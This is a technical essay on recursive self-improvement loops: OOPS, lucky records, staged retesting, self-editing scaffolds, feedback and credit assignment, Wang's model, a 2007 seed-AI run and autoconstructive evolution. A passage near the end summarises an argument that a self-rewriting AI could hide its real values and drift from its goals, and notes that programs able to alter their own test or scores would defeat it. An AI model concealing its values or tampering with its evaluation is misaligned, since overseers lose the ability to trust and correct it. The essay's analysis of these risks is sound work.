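Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, using an ordinary PC and a language of just over 70 instructions. In a week, it could not solve the puzzle for more than three discs. He then gave it an easier series of problems before the Hanoi puzzles, in which it had to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos for a given *n*. Both series ran from *n* = 1 to *n* = 30, where *n* is the number of discs in the Hanoi puzzles.

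| Problem solved | Total steps so far | What the search had found |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, *n* = 1 | under 480,000 | a program for this case only |
| *n* = 5 | 3 × 10⁹ | a long, clumsy extension of earlier code |
| *n* = 6 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ (0.3 days) | a fresh five-instruction program that works for every *n* |
| *n* = 30 | 20,000 steps later | the same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disc | under 500 steps later | a single move |
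| 2 discs | 2.6 × 10¹¹ (over a day) | a fresh program for up to two discs |
| 3 discs | 5.41 × 10¹¹ (about 3 days) | a fresh ten-instruction program that works for any number of discs |
| 30 discs | 6.79 × 10¹¹ (about 4 days) | the same program |

The run tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs. The 30-disc case used 33 billion steps, or 5% of the run's total steps. According to Schmidhuber, the standard planning programs of the time tended to fail beyond 15 discs because they searched through moves rather than programs that generate moves.

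The Hanoi program began with three instructions that raised the probability of every instruction in the program for ones and twos, but it did not call that program. Both problems have recursive solutions, in which a program calls itself on a smaller case, so the instructions for defining and calling a procedure were useful again. The higher probabilities raised the chance of drawing the complete Hanoi program from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, equivalent to guessing 33 bits instead of 44. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about a thousand times faster, so that it took a few days instead of several years.

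This is a small, clear case of what the 2007 proposal needs, where solving one problem improves the search for a solution to the next. However, Schmidhuber had done much of the work himself by supplying instructions for moving a disc and relabelling the pegs, making them more likely than most others, and choosing the practice problems. OOPS does not invent easier problems for itself, and a badly chosen series can take more time than it saves. Schmidhuber calculated that the search would have solved ten discs in under an hour with no practice if it had used only the seven instructions in the essential part of the program, all equally likely.

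cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, a recent simplified version, goes further in that direction. It has four instructions: one moves a disc, one calls the last stored program, and two relabel the pegs. After solving the puzzle for two discs, it tried 3,232 programs in 12 milliseconds and found a six-instruction program that solves it for three or more. Choosing among four instructions takes two bits, so that program is only 12 bits long. The machine also restores the peg labels after each call, which the original left to the program. cybertronai estimates that without reuse, three discs would need a program of about 21 instructions, and there are 4²¹, or about 4 trillion, programs of that length.

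Even with reuse, search time grows exponentially with the length of the new code in each solution. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer as massive as the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might take about a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but that an additional 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

### Records that happen by chance

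OOPS can check a solution to the Towers of Hanoi exactly, but many test scores depend partly on luck. The sampled questions may happen to suit one candidate, or the candidate may use random numbers. Luck matters more in a loop than in an ordinary exam because the loop picks the highest of a very large number of scores.

Suppose *n* candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, with no ties. The first sets a record automatically. The second beats it with probability 1/2, and the third beats both with probability 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records is therefore

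1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58.

That gives 7.5 records in a thousand candidates and 14.4 in a million, so a loop that promotes every record-breaker would promote about 14 in a million candidates even if the candidates never improved.

Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), checked the formula against the weather in Vancouver. It predicts 4.76 records in 65 years, and 48 counts from the monthly rainfall data, covering record highs and lows read forwards and backwards in time, averaged 4.77. Records in athletics are more frequent than the formula predicts because athletes have improved. A builder can likewise compare the number of record scores with the number expected from luck. For a million equally able candidates, that number is about 14, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a count near 14 is no evidence of progress, while luck would rarely produce 25.

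The timing of the records doesn't distinguish luck from progress either. More than half of the 14 fall within the first thousand candidates, and the rest are spread over the other 999,000. A loop that is making no progress therefore looks like one that improved quickly and then ran into harder problems. The 2007 run fits this pattern, but its two promotions are too few to tell.

These figures also affect the suggestion in *A fitness test of a fitness test* that the best test might be the one that most often yields a new generator that has set a record and then written another record-breaker. A test that gave random scores would also yield some of these, so the blogger proposed that every test should start from a core of real tasks, such as compressing a string. Even then, a builder comparing two tests should first subtract the number of promotions expected from luck.

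The size of a lucky record is as troublesome as the number. If scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the highest of *n* lies on average about

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. This approximation comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For a million scores it gives 4.87.

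Suppose a million candidates take a test of 100 questions, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5, so the best will be about 50 + 4.87 × 5, or 74. A better candidate, with a 60% chance on every question, has a chance below one in 300 of beating that score. The loop has therefore promoted a program that is no better than the rest, and will almost always reject the better candidate because its score is lower.

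Finance has the same problem. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) points out that analysts can now try millions of investment strategies on past data, and that picking the best performer favors strategies that merely fit that data.

### Retesting, staged tests and a random baseline

The simplest remedy is to retest each record-breaker on new problems. Good luck on the old questions does not carry over, so the false champion with 74 would average 50 on the retest. Retesting adds little running time because there are so few record-breakers. Giving 14 of them 1,000 new questions each adds 14,000 questions to the 100 million that the candidates have already answered.

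The builder must also replace the old record with the retested score, or the loop will keep rejecting better candidates that score below 74. But with the record back at 50, nearly half of all later candidates will beat it on their first test. The loop therefore needs a cut-off between 50 and 74, and it should give more questions to the candidates that pass.

Suppose a candidate must get 60 of the first 100 questions right, and then 570 of 1,000 new ones. About 2.8% of ordinary candidates pass the first stage, and about one in 190,000 of those pass the second, so a million ordinary candidates would produce about 0.15 false promotions. A candidate who answers 60% of questions correctly on average passes both stages 53% of the time. An ordinary candidate answers an average of only 128 questions, compared with 1,100 for the full test.

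Many real systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and *AutoML-Zero*, use stages. However, an early stage has the same problem as a short test, because a first stage of 1,000 steps would eliminate program B.

A builder can borrow a remedy from Levin by drawing each candidate's step limit at random. Half the candidates get 1,000 steps, a quarter get 2,000, an eighth get 4,000, and so on. One copy of program B in 32 would then get at least 32,000 steps and score 69 or more, which is higher than A can score. Each doubling adds the same amount to the average limit, so with ten doublings, which reach about a million steps, the average is 5.5 times the basic 1,000. Schmidhuber reports that searches with random time limits did better than traditional methods on some toy problems.

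Even if retesting shows that a program is good, the loop may not be the reason. To test whether the loop helped, the builder should run the original random seed, without promotions, for as many candidates and steps as the loop, and retest its best program in the same way. The budgets must match because the best of a larger sample tends to score higher even without any learning. By the formula above, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the expected maximum from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. The loop and the comparison each need several runs, since a single run of either can be lucky.

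### Predicting a score before running the program

When candidates take a long time to test, a builder may want to reject some without running them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) tried this with a language model that edited its own scaffold, which consisted of a prompt and a loop that wrote a solution, ran tests and retried once.

Each run started by producing 96 edits and measuring every edited scaffold four times on 16 problems. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the score from the parent scaffold's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. They used a trained model to turn the edit into a list of 1,536 numbers, then condensed the list to eight with random weights.

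The search had 24 steps. At each step, the model proposed eight edits, and the search ran only the one with the highest predicted score. Scores on a separate set of 48 or 64 problems determined which four scaffolds to keep as parents and which one to return at the end. The final score came from 100 or 145 held-out problems not used for these choices, so a scaffold chosen because of a lucky score had no advantage on them.

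The researchers compared the full formula with one that used only the parent's score, and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. All three methods had the same testing budget. The two formula methods used about two thirds of it or more to measure the first 96 edits, so they tested 24 new scaffolds during the search, while the Huxley-Gödel method could test 144 or 176. The table gives the average percentage of held-out problems solved over twelve runs. HumanEval+ consists of short Python exercises.

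| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of the first 96 edits | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Parent's score only | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Full formula | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The full formula came first in all four columns, but some of its leads could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it led the version that used only the parent's score by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0) and Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points (−0.9 to 4.7). With Claude on HumanEval+, the intervals for its leads over the parent-only version and the best early edit both included zero.

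The Polyglot results are stronger. The leads over the parent-only version were 4.8 points with Claude and 5.4 with GPT-4o. Judging by the spread between runs, their standard errors are about 1.8 and 1.4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain them. The leads over Huxley-Gödel selection, 1.2 and 2.7 points, are each less than two standard errors.

In the first step of the search, all eight proposals have the same parent, so we can see what the text of an edit contributes on its own. Choosing by the formula gave scaffolds that scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than those from taking the first proposal.

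The predictions were weak. Their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The best of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Choosing the best of eight by these predictions would gain roughly 18% to 34% of that, or 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations. That can still be worthwhile when a prediction takes almost no computation and a test takes dozens of calls to a language model.

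The row for the best early edit is a baseline without repeated self-editing. That edit achieved 28% to 65% of the full method's gain over the original scaffold, with less testing. A loop that starts from random code would get little from the formula at first, because nearly all of its first 96 candidates would have the same score, leaving nothing to fit.

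## Passing the score back to the generator

The proposal returns each candidate's score to the program that wrote it, so that a generator can learn from its results while it is still writing candidates. The seed gains nothing from this, because it prints random symbols regardless of its input. Until the first promotion, and perhaps long after it, the scores affect the run only by determining which program writes the next candidates.

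Selection can work without any feedback of this kind. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) describes an early case, Nils Aall Barricelli's experiments with self-copying patterns of numbers. When two patterns competed for the same space, the computer used each as a strategy in a simple game and let the winner reproduce there, without passing the result to either pattern.

To learn from a score, a program has to remember what it printed, compare the score with an earlier one and change its next output accordingly. No program on the toy machine can do this, because the machine has only one memory cell and reading a score overwrites it, so a program cannot hold both an output and its score. A builder needs a machine with more memory, and then has to wait for a program that happens to contain a learning rule. Such programs were rare even in the restricted language of *AutoML-Zero*.

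The test must also reward the rule when it appears. *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* describes such a test, which scored learning rules for the perceptron, a very simple neural network, by how efficiently they learned. The search for rules used genetic programming, which makes new programs by randomly changing old ones and splicing them together. Schmidhuber points out that genetic programming never learns better ways of making programs. In the 2007 loop, a good learner could take over writing new programs.

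### Finding forty bits

Suppose a generator has to print one particular string of 40 bits. If the only feedback is whether each attempt passed or failed, it has to guess. Random guessing takes 2⁴⁰ tries on average, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and trying the strings in order without repeats takes about half as many.

Now suppose the test reports the number of wrong bits. The generator can keep its last string, flip one bit chosen at random, and undo the flip if the number goes up. A random string starts with about 20 wrong bits. When *k* bits are wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability *k*/40, so the next improvement takes 40/*k* tries on average. The whole search takes

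40/20 + 40/19 + … + 40/1 = 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) ≈ 144 tries.

The last wrong bit accounts for 40 of them, because by then most flips spoil a bit that was right. Flipping the bits in order takes only 40 flips in total.

| Feedback | Method | Tries for 40 bits | Tries for 80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | new random string each time | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Number of wrong bits | new random string each time | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
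| Pass or fail on one ten-bit part at a time | new random part each time | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Number of wrong bits | flip a random bit | 144 | 342 |
| Better or worse | flip each bit in order | 40 | 80 |

In the second row, the generator gets the more detailed feedback and ignores it, as the seed does. Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) points out that a device for telling which of two attempts is better cannot, by itself, improve on exhaustive search. The searcher also needs a way to pick new attempts that resemble the good ones. Flipping one bit works here because strings that differ by one bit have scores that differ by one.

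A test that counts wrong bits must already contain the right ones. In a similar example from *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (Fogel, 1994), evolutionary search starts from 100 random strings of 100 bits and quickly arrives at a string of 100 ones. The score is the number of ones, so anyone who read the formula could write down the answer without a search.

A builder usually knows what a program should print, but not which program would print it. The test can therefore grade the output, but a program that is nearly right may print something completely wrong. On the toy machine, the program 0123 adds one to each digit. The program 1123 differs by only one symbol, but it never reads its input, runs until the step limit and scores 0. In hard problems, a small change often has either no effect on the score or a very large one, which Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon",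 after the flat-topped hills. A search that takes small steps therefore gets little guidance from the score.

### What the 2007 run rewarded

The first run used graded feedback. According to *12:50, press Return*, the scoring function tested how well a generator could write programs when told how close each one came to what the builders wanted. The builders must therefore have had a target in mind, but the blogger did not describe it.

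This test suits the purpose better than the one in the August proposal because it directly rewards a generator for using feedback. But the target has to change from test to test. If it were always the same 40 bits, a program could do well by always printing one lucky string. The best of a million random strings would typically have 34 or 35 bits right. With a new random target for every test, a program that ignores the feedback averages 20 whatever it prints, so a reliable score above 20 must come from learning.

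A builder can check whether a generator learns from its scores by giving it the scores in shuffled order. If the generator does just as well, it is not learning from them. The blogger reported no such check, so the first run may have promoted programs that never used their feedback.

### Which instruction earned the score

A score applies to a whole program, so a generator can reuse what worked only if it can identify which parts were responsible. This problem, called credit assignment, appeared in one of the earliest attempts to make a computer write its own programs. Turing had already tried to teach a small machine of this kind, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

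Richard Friedberg, a medical student, ran his experiment at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957. *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* in The Harvard Crimson reported that he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, connected to a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman's programs had 64 instructions, and its problems were very simple, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (1 only if both are 1) and putting the answer in a given place.

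Friedberg (1958), in *A Learning Machine*, proposed trying many programs and choosing, for each location in the program, the instruction most often associated with success. After a successful run, the instructions in that program became more likely to appear in the same locations again. The machine learned to solve some of the problems, but according to Minsky, it took about 1,000 times longer than chance. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was as far from the ultimate goals of the research as the man who first noticed that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

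The toy machine shows that a record of single instructions can help the generator, but only partly. Only three of the machine's 256 four-symbol programs add one: 0123, 1203 and 2013. A complete record of all 256 would show that successful programs have a 3 in last place and nowhere else. A generator that followed this record would choose among 27 programs, of which three work, so it would succeed one time in nine instead of one in 85.

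It would then stop improving. In each of the first three places, 0, 1 and 2 have all succeeded once, so the record gives no reason to prefer one over another. Their order matters because the machine must read, add and print in a cycle. A record of neighbouring pairs would show this, because 01, 12 and 20 are the only pairs that occur before the final 3.

Minsky made the same criticism of Friedberg's design. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, so rewarding instructions one by one should not work well. Friedberg's machine also started with hardly any successes to learn from. It changed one instruction at a time, so it kept testing programs almost identical to those that had just failed. Knierim and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they made small random changes in BFF.

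In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine. After a series of changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, it did only a little worse than chance. They also ran versions that did not score instructions, which generally did worse, and concluded that such scoring can help a machine learn.

Minsky disagreed. He thought each change had only made the search take larger steps, so that it behaved more like random guessing and its results moved closer to chance. He wanted to see a result better than chance before accepting that the machine had learned anything useful. His explanation fits the improvement since 1958, but it does not obviously explain why the versions with scoring beat those without. Both sides can be right, because scoring may have helped a search that was still worse than drawing whole programs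 at random. Minsky's comparison is the one that matters to somebody building the loop, because random drawing takes less computation.

The second paper's clearest success came from splitting problems into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, without scoring instructions. If two parts take 100,000 tries each, the search takes 200,000 tries when each part has its own test, but 10¹⁰ when the score changes only once both are right. Minsky concluded that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, unless it starts with advanced resources or can carry out the "fantastic exploratory processes" of evolution. A trained language model is an example of advanced resources.

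The choice of language can also make credit easier to assign. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) recommends functional programs, in which evaluating one expression cannot change the data that another uses. Editing part of such a program has a more predictable effect on the whole. BFF is at the other extreme, since any instruction may overwrite any other. Fogel notes that the results of mutations in living things are similarly hard to predict, because one gene can affect several traits and several genes can affect one trait.

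### How much a score can carry

Even perfect credit assignment cannot extract more information than a score contains. An answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit. A score with *m* distinguishable values carries at most log₂ *m* bits. For the toy test of twenty sequences, a builder could send back any of the following:

| Feedback on each candidate | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Better or worse than the record | 1 bit |
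| Score from 0 to 20 | 4.4 bits |
| Right or wrong on each question | 20 bits |
| The correct digit for each question | 40 bits |

The last two rows carry much more information, but they make it easier to memorise the test, so the builder would have to write new sequences every time. Written explanations can carry even more, but only a generator that can already read, such as one built on a language model, can use them.

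Feedback reaches its maximum only when every answer is equally likely. In the 40-bit search, flipping a bit for the first time makes a random string better or worse with equal probability, so each answer carries exactly one bit and 40 answers are enough. "Pass or fail" also has two possible answers, but a pass has a probability of only *p* = 2⁻⁴⁰. The average information in such an answer is

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ bits.

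At that rate, 40 bits take about 10¹² answers, which agrees with the direct calculation. The feedback is nearly as poor early in a run from random code. If 99% of candidates score 0 and the rest all get the same higher score, each score carries about 0.08 bits of information.

Luck reduces the information further. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so a score can carry at most 6.7 bits. If luck and real differences in ability each add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, the score carries ½ log₂(1 + 5²/5²) = ½ bit of information about ability.

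A generator therefore has to average over many scores. Minsky describes a simple rule for this. If *p* is the probability of a choice, a reward changes it to *θp* + (1 − *θ*), and a failure changes it to *θp*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *θ* = 0.9, one reward raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55, and ten in a row raise it to 0.83. A value of *θ* closer to 1 reduces the effect of luck but makes learning slower.

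Despite these losses, feedback could in principle give the loop far more information than promotion does. Picking the best of a million candidates conveys at most log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. A million scores at half a bit each could convey up to 500,000 bits to a generator able to use them. The true figure would be lower because similar candidates provide much of the same information, but the gap is large enough that a learning rule would be very valuable once the loop found one.

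Games pose the same problem on a larger scale. Minsky imagines a chess game with a million decisions. The result, a win, loss or draw, carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so if each decision were a separate yes-or-no choice to learn, a player would need at least 630,000 games. Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, doubted that a player could learn anything from such results in a reasonable time. He proposed dividing the game into goals and subgoals, so that a player could learn from each one it achieved or missed.

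Arthur Samuel's checkers program produced graded feedback without an answer key. At each move, it estimated the value of its position directly, then estimated it again by looking several moves ahead. It used the difference to correct the first estimate, so it could learn at every move. By 1961, Minsky credited it with matching average human ability. A generator might similarly learn to predict its candidates' scores and correct itself when its predictions are wrong. Minsky warned, however, that a machine that rewards itself may drift towards values that no longer help it, so the real test still has to correct it from time to time.

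### The objection from experience

The commenter who objected that generated programs would predict no better than chance thought the 2007 proposal had the process backwards. The commenter argued that people predict from experience, so a program should start with raw sensory data, look for patterns in it, test how well each pattern predicts, and build up to more complex ones.

The objection is right about the average generated program, and on a test that weights every sequence equally, it holds for every program by the no-free-lunch theorem. But how well a program predicts does not depend on where it came from. The copier, 0231, predicts a constant sequence perfectly whether somebody worked it out from data or drew it at random. Experience makes a good program more likely to turn up, so it affects only how long the search takes.

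When the questions come from real data, the test supplies the experience, and promotion keeps the programs that fit that data. The commenter's own method also proposes patterns and tests them against data. The main difference is that the commenter's method draws its patterns from the data, while the seed has to guess them.

How far this reply holds depends on the test. If the builder generates every sequence by running random programs, the scores carry information only about the virtual machine. That is not enough for predicting the weather, but it may be enough for puzzles and mathematics, where the rules determine the answer. Schmidhuber's OOPS, for example, solved the Towers of Hanoi for 30 discs with no information about the world beyond what he had built into its language and problems.

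Promotion supplies at most 20 bits of information per million candidates. A program that cannot learn must get all its knowledge this way, because that knowledge has to be written into its code. A program that can learn also gets information from the questions themselves, and a megabyte of real text in its input contains up to eight million bits. The objection is therefore strong against a loop that has to discover facts about the world by guessing them, but much weaker if the loop only has to discover a short learning rule and can then give it plenty of data.

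*Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) compares today's investment in superintelligence to an imaginary 1925 in which every carmaker promises a car that needs no fuel. In the loop, the fuel corresponds to information from outside. Without it, a program can deduce more from what it already contains but cannot find out which of many possible worlds it is in.

Akira Pyinya's forum post *ACI#4: Seed AI is the new Perpetual Motion Machine* uses the same comparison for a different argument. A seed AI is supposed to keep its original goals each time it rewrites itself. Pyinya argues that every method of preserving them will eventually fail, because a designer cannot reliably put values into something smarter than itself, and the smarter system can hide its real values. Small changes could also build up unnoticed. A seed AI that expected to lose its goals might have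 no reason to improve itself.

Whether the goals "eventually" change depends on how the risk changes from one rewrite to the next. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of altering the goals, they have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, the chance that they ever change is below 2%. Pyinya considers the possibility that smarter systems will be better at preserving their goals, but doubts that anyone could make them use their intelligence for that purpose. The post doesn't estimate the risk, so it gives a reason to expect failure but doesn't prove that failure is certain.

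The argument has less force against the 2007 loop, which does not need its generators to value anything. The goal of improvement is built into the test and the promotion rule, and a better candidate can still replace a generator that pursues something else. Pyinya similarly suggests that competition between intelligent systems could drive improvement even if their values change. But this protection lasts only while the programs cannot alter the test or the scores it returns.

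## Deciding which program becomes the next generator

Until a generator learns from its scores, the loop can improve only by promoting better generators. The August 2007 proposal always promotes the highest scorer. On the toy machine, that rule promoted the program 0231, which predicted digits well but, once promoted, printed only strings of scores. The builder wants the candidate that will write the best programs, which may not be the highest scorer.

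### An ideal score for generators

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) reduces the loop to a small mathematical model. The model has a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The current program prints another program from the set. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current program tries again.

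Wang assumed that each program prints the others with fixed probabilities. This makes the loop a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. The model leaves out learning from feedback, so promotion is its only source of improvement.

Wang's example has four programs. Call them A, B, C and D, and suppose that the loop is looking for A.

| Generator | Prints A | Prints B | Prints C | Prints D | Ideal score |
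|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| D | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.06 |

A generator's ideal score is the average number of programs that the loop will print, starting from that generator, until it gets A. Calculating it looks circular, because the wait depends on which programs may take over, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoided the circle by settling the scores one at a time, from best to worst:

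1. A gets 0, because the loop has already arrived.
2. Suppose for now that only A can take over from the others. B prints A three times in four, so it needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 tries on average. C needs 4, and D never prints A. B has the shortest wait, so its score is 4/3.
3. Now B can take over as well. C prints A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and something no better than itself the other half. Its average wait *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½*E*, which gives *E* = 8/3.
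4. D prints B with probability 0.58 and otherwise prints itself, so *E* = 1 + 0.58 × 4/3 + 0.42*E*, or about 3.06. That is longer than C's wait, so C comes third with 8/3. D never prints C, so its own score stays at 3.06.

C's wait drops from 4 to 8/3 when B can be promoted on the way. D never prints A, but it is nearly as good a starting point as C because it often prints B.

A misleading score can stop the loop permanently. Suppose a puzzle test ranks the programs A, D, B, C from best to worst, and the loop starts with C. The first program to replace C is equally likely to be A, B or D, so it is D in one run out of three. D can print only itself and B, which the test ranks lower, so those runs never find A.

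Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, or about a million. The starting program printed every program with equal probability, like the 2007 seed, and each of the others could print only 10 to 100 randomly selected programs. With the ideal score, each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps, so the search time grew with the logarithm of the number of programs. Random search would need about a million draws to find one program in the largest set. All 100 of Wang's runs on a set of that size reached the best program.

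The random links make the best program much easier to reach. A generator that can print 55 programs, the average number, could have up to 55⁴ (about nine million) descendants four generations later. Short chains therefore connect most programs to the best one, and each link has a fair chance of turning up. Nobody knows whether real programs are linked by such short chains, and most random programs print no useful programs.

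A more serious problem, which Wang acknowledged, is that calculating the ideal scores takes longer than trying every program in the set. For 2²⁰ programs, the calculation must go through about 58 million links, and it cannot start until the best program is known. As a practical substitute, Wang suggested giving each program a programming task that a computer can mark, but left open how the loop would behave if such a score were biased or noisy.

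### The September 2007 run

The blogger had tried a score of this kind eleven years earlier. *12:50, press Return* describes how the blogger and a friend called Nils finished the first version of their seed AI in a one-night sprint. A generator's score depended on how well it used feedback to write programs close to what the two friends wanted.

Promotion had two stages. A generator with the best score so far became the Challenger and got a chance to print new generators. If one of these beat the record, the Challenger became the Master, and the new record holder became the next Challenger. A Master had therefore scored well and had printed another program that scored better.

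This rule would probably have stopped 0231 on the toy machine. As Challenger, the copier would have printed strings of scores, and it would never have become Master unless one of them happened to beat 8.

Soon after the two friends started the run, the random seed found Challengers. The first new Master appeared after about 15 seconds. It eventually printed a Challenger that became Master in turn, the third generation if the seed counts as the first.

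The rule has a weakness that depends on how many tries a Challenger gets, which the blogger did not specify. Suppose the loop has scored *n* generators and the Challenger prints *m* more. If all of them are equally good and only luck separates their scores, the highest of the *n* + *m* scores is equally likely to belong to any of them. It belongs to one of the Challenger's with probability

*m*/(*n* + *m*).

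A worthless Challenger that gets as many tries as the loop has already made therefore becomes Master half the time, and one with unlimited tries eventually always does. Limiting *m* to a twentieth of *n* reduces the chance to one in 21. But under that limit, even a good generator, 20 times as likely as the seed to beat any given record, would pass only about half the time.

The run showed that the machinery worked and that a random seed on a forgiving virtual machine could find higher-scoring programs within seconds. It is still unclear whether promotion helped. The friends reported no control run in which the seed kept printing for the same time without being replaced, so luck may explain both promotions.

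Since they could not yet inspect the programs, several other explanations are possible. A Master might have written better programs just by printing some symbols more often than others, which helped a great deal in BFF. That would be a real improvement, but the gains would soon stop. If the scores involved any luck, a Challenger could also have printed copies of itself until one scored well by chance.

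The blogger was delighted with the result and wrote that the next requirements were a better test, a way to look inside the programs and a lot more hardware. The blogger estimated that the task could keep all of Google's computers busy for a year.

### A test for choosing the test

Two days later, *A fitness test of a fitness test* suggested looking for a better test, one on which a program's score correlates strongly with its ability to write programs that score even higher. The blogger considered this correlation necessary for a good test and thought it might even be sufficient. In practice, the best test might be the one that produces new Masters most often. This standard would also count against tests that take too long to run.

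The post describes two trivial tests that a builder would have to rule out. The first gives every program a perfect score. It fails by the blogger's own standard because no program can beat a perfect score, so no new Masters appear. The second gives every program a random score. This still produces some Masters by chance, so the blogger wanted every test to start from a core of real tasks.

The blogger's original criterion, the correlation between a program's score and the scores of the programs it writes, is better than the number of Masters. If scores are random, this correlation is zero, so the test fails even without a core of real tasks.

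Even a strong correlation is not enough, though. Suppose the score is the length of the program. A program that prints itself with one extra symbol will beat the record, and so will each of its descendants. High scorers do write higher scorers on this test, and new Masters appear as fast as the machine can run, but the programs only get longer. Building the test around a core of real tasks prevents this only if nothing else can raise the score.

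The number of Masters also depends on how finely the test measures. A test of twenty questions can produce at most twenty records above zero, while scoring the same questions by compression allows far more. A builder who counts Masters would prefer the finer scale even if both scoring methods ranked programs in almost the same order.

Comparing tests in either way takes a lot of computation, because each one needs several complete runs of the loop. The blogger hoped the test could evolve too, perhaps together with the programs, but admitted this might be just a dream.

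### Programs that write their own offspring

The idea of selecting programs that also write the next programs predates the 2007 proposal. In a 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving those strategies is also a problem, so the system should improve how it does that too. Schmidhuber proposed applying evolution to its own methods.

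To try out a related idea, Schmidhuber built a small programming language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. The thesis reports a few results but no concrete case of self-reference. Schmidhuber concluded that the available computers were clearly too weak for such a case to be likely in a reasonable time, and described the work as more inspiring than practical.

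Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, and several colleagues developed a version that did solve problems, which they call autoconstructive evolution. Each program tries to solve a problem set by the experimenter and also writes its own children. Selection depends only on how well a program solves the problem, but a program that writes bad children will soon have no descendants, so good ways of writing children can spread.

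Their programs use Push, a language designed partly for this purpose. It keeps each type of data on its own stack, and an instruction does nothing if the data it needs is missing. Random code therefore runs without errors, as it did on the 2007 virtual machine. Pushpop, an early system, could solve only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from examples.

*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) described a more capable system, AutoDoG. One of its main features was a defence against self-copying. A fairly good program that copies itself exactly can quickly fill the population, and evolution then stops because the copies can only make more copies. Earlier systems had simply banned clones.

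AutoDoG tests a new program by having it write several temporary children, with itself as the other parent. The children must differ from each other and from the program, though not all by the same amount from the program. If the program fails, the system replaces it with a new random program. If the random program also fails, the system uses an empty program instead.

The system chooses parents by lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test case at a time rather than by total score. For each parent, it shuffles the test cases and keeps only the programs in the whole population that do best on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and so on. A program that is unusually good at a few difficult cases can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor, which keeps the population more varied.

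The researchers tested AutoDoG on a task from a collection of introductory programming exercises. The program must print a text with each space replaced by a line break and count the characters that are not spaces. The researchers had never seen random generation solve this task. AutoDoG solved it in 5% to 10% of runs, while the best earlier work, which used mutation methods designed by people, solved it in about half. Slides by Spector (2017) report a success rate of up to about 95% within 300 generations for ordinary evolution in the same programming language.

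At those rates, AutoDoG, which makes programs discover their own methods of variation, takes an average of 10 to 20 runs to find one solution, while the best ordinary version takes barely more than one. But autoconstruction apparently solved some problems that other methods didn't, since Spector's list of 29 benchmark problems has a separate category for them.

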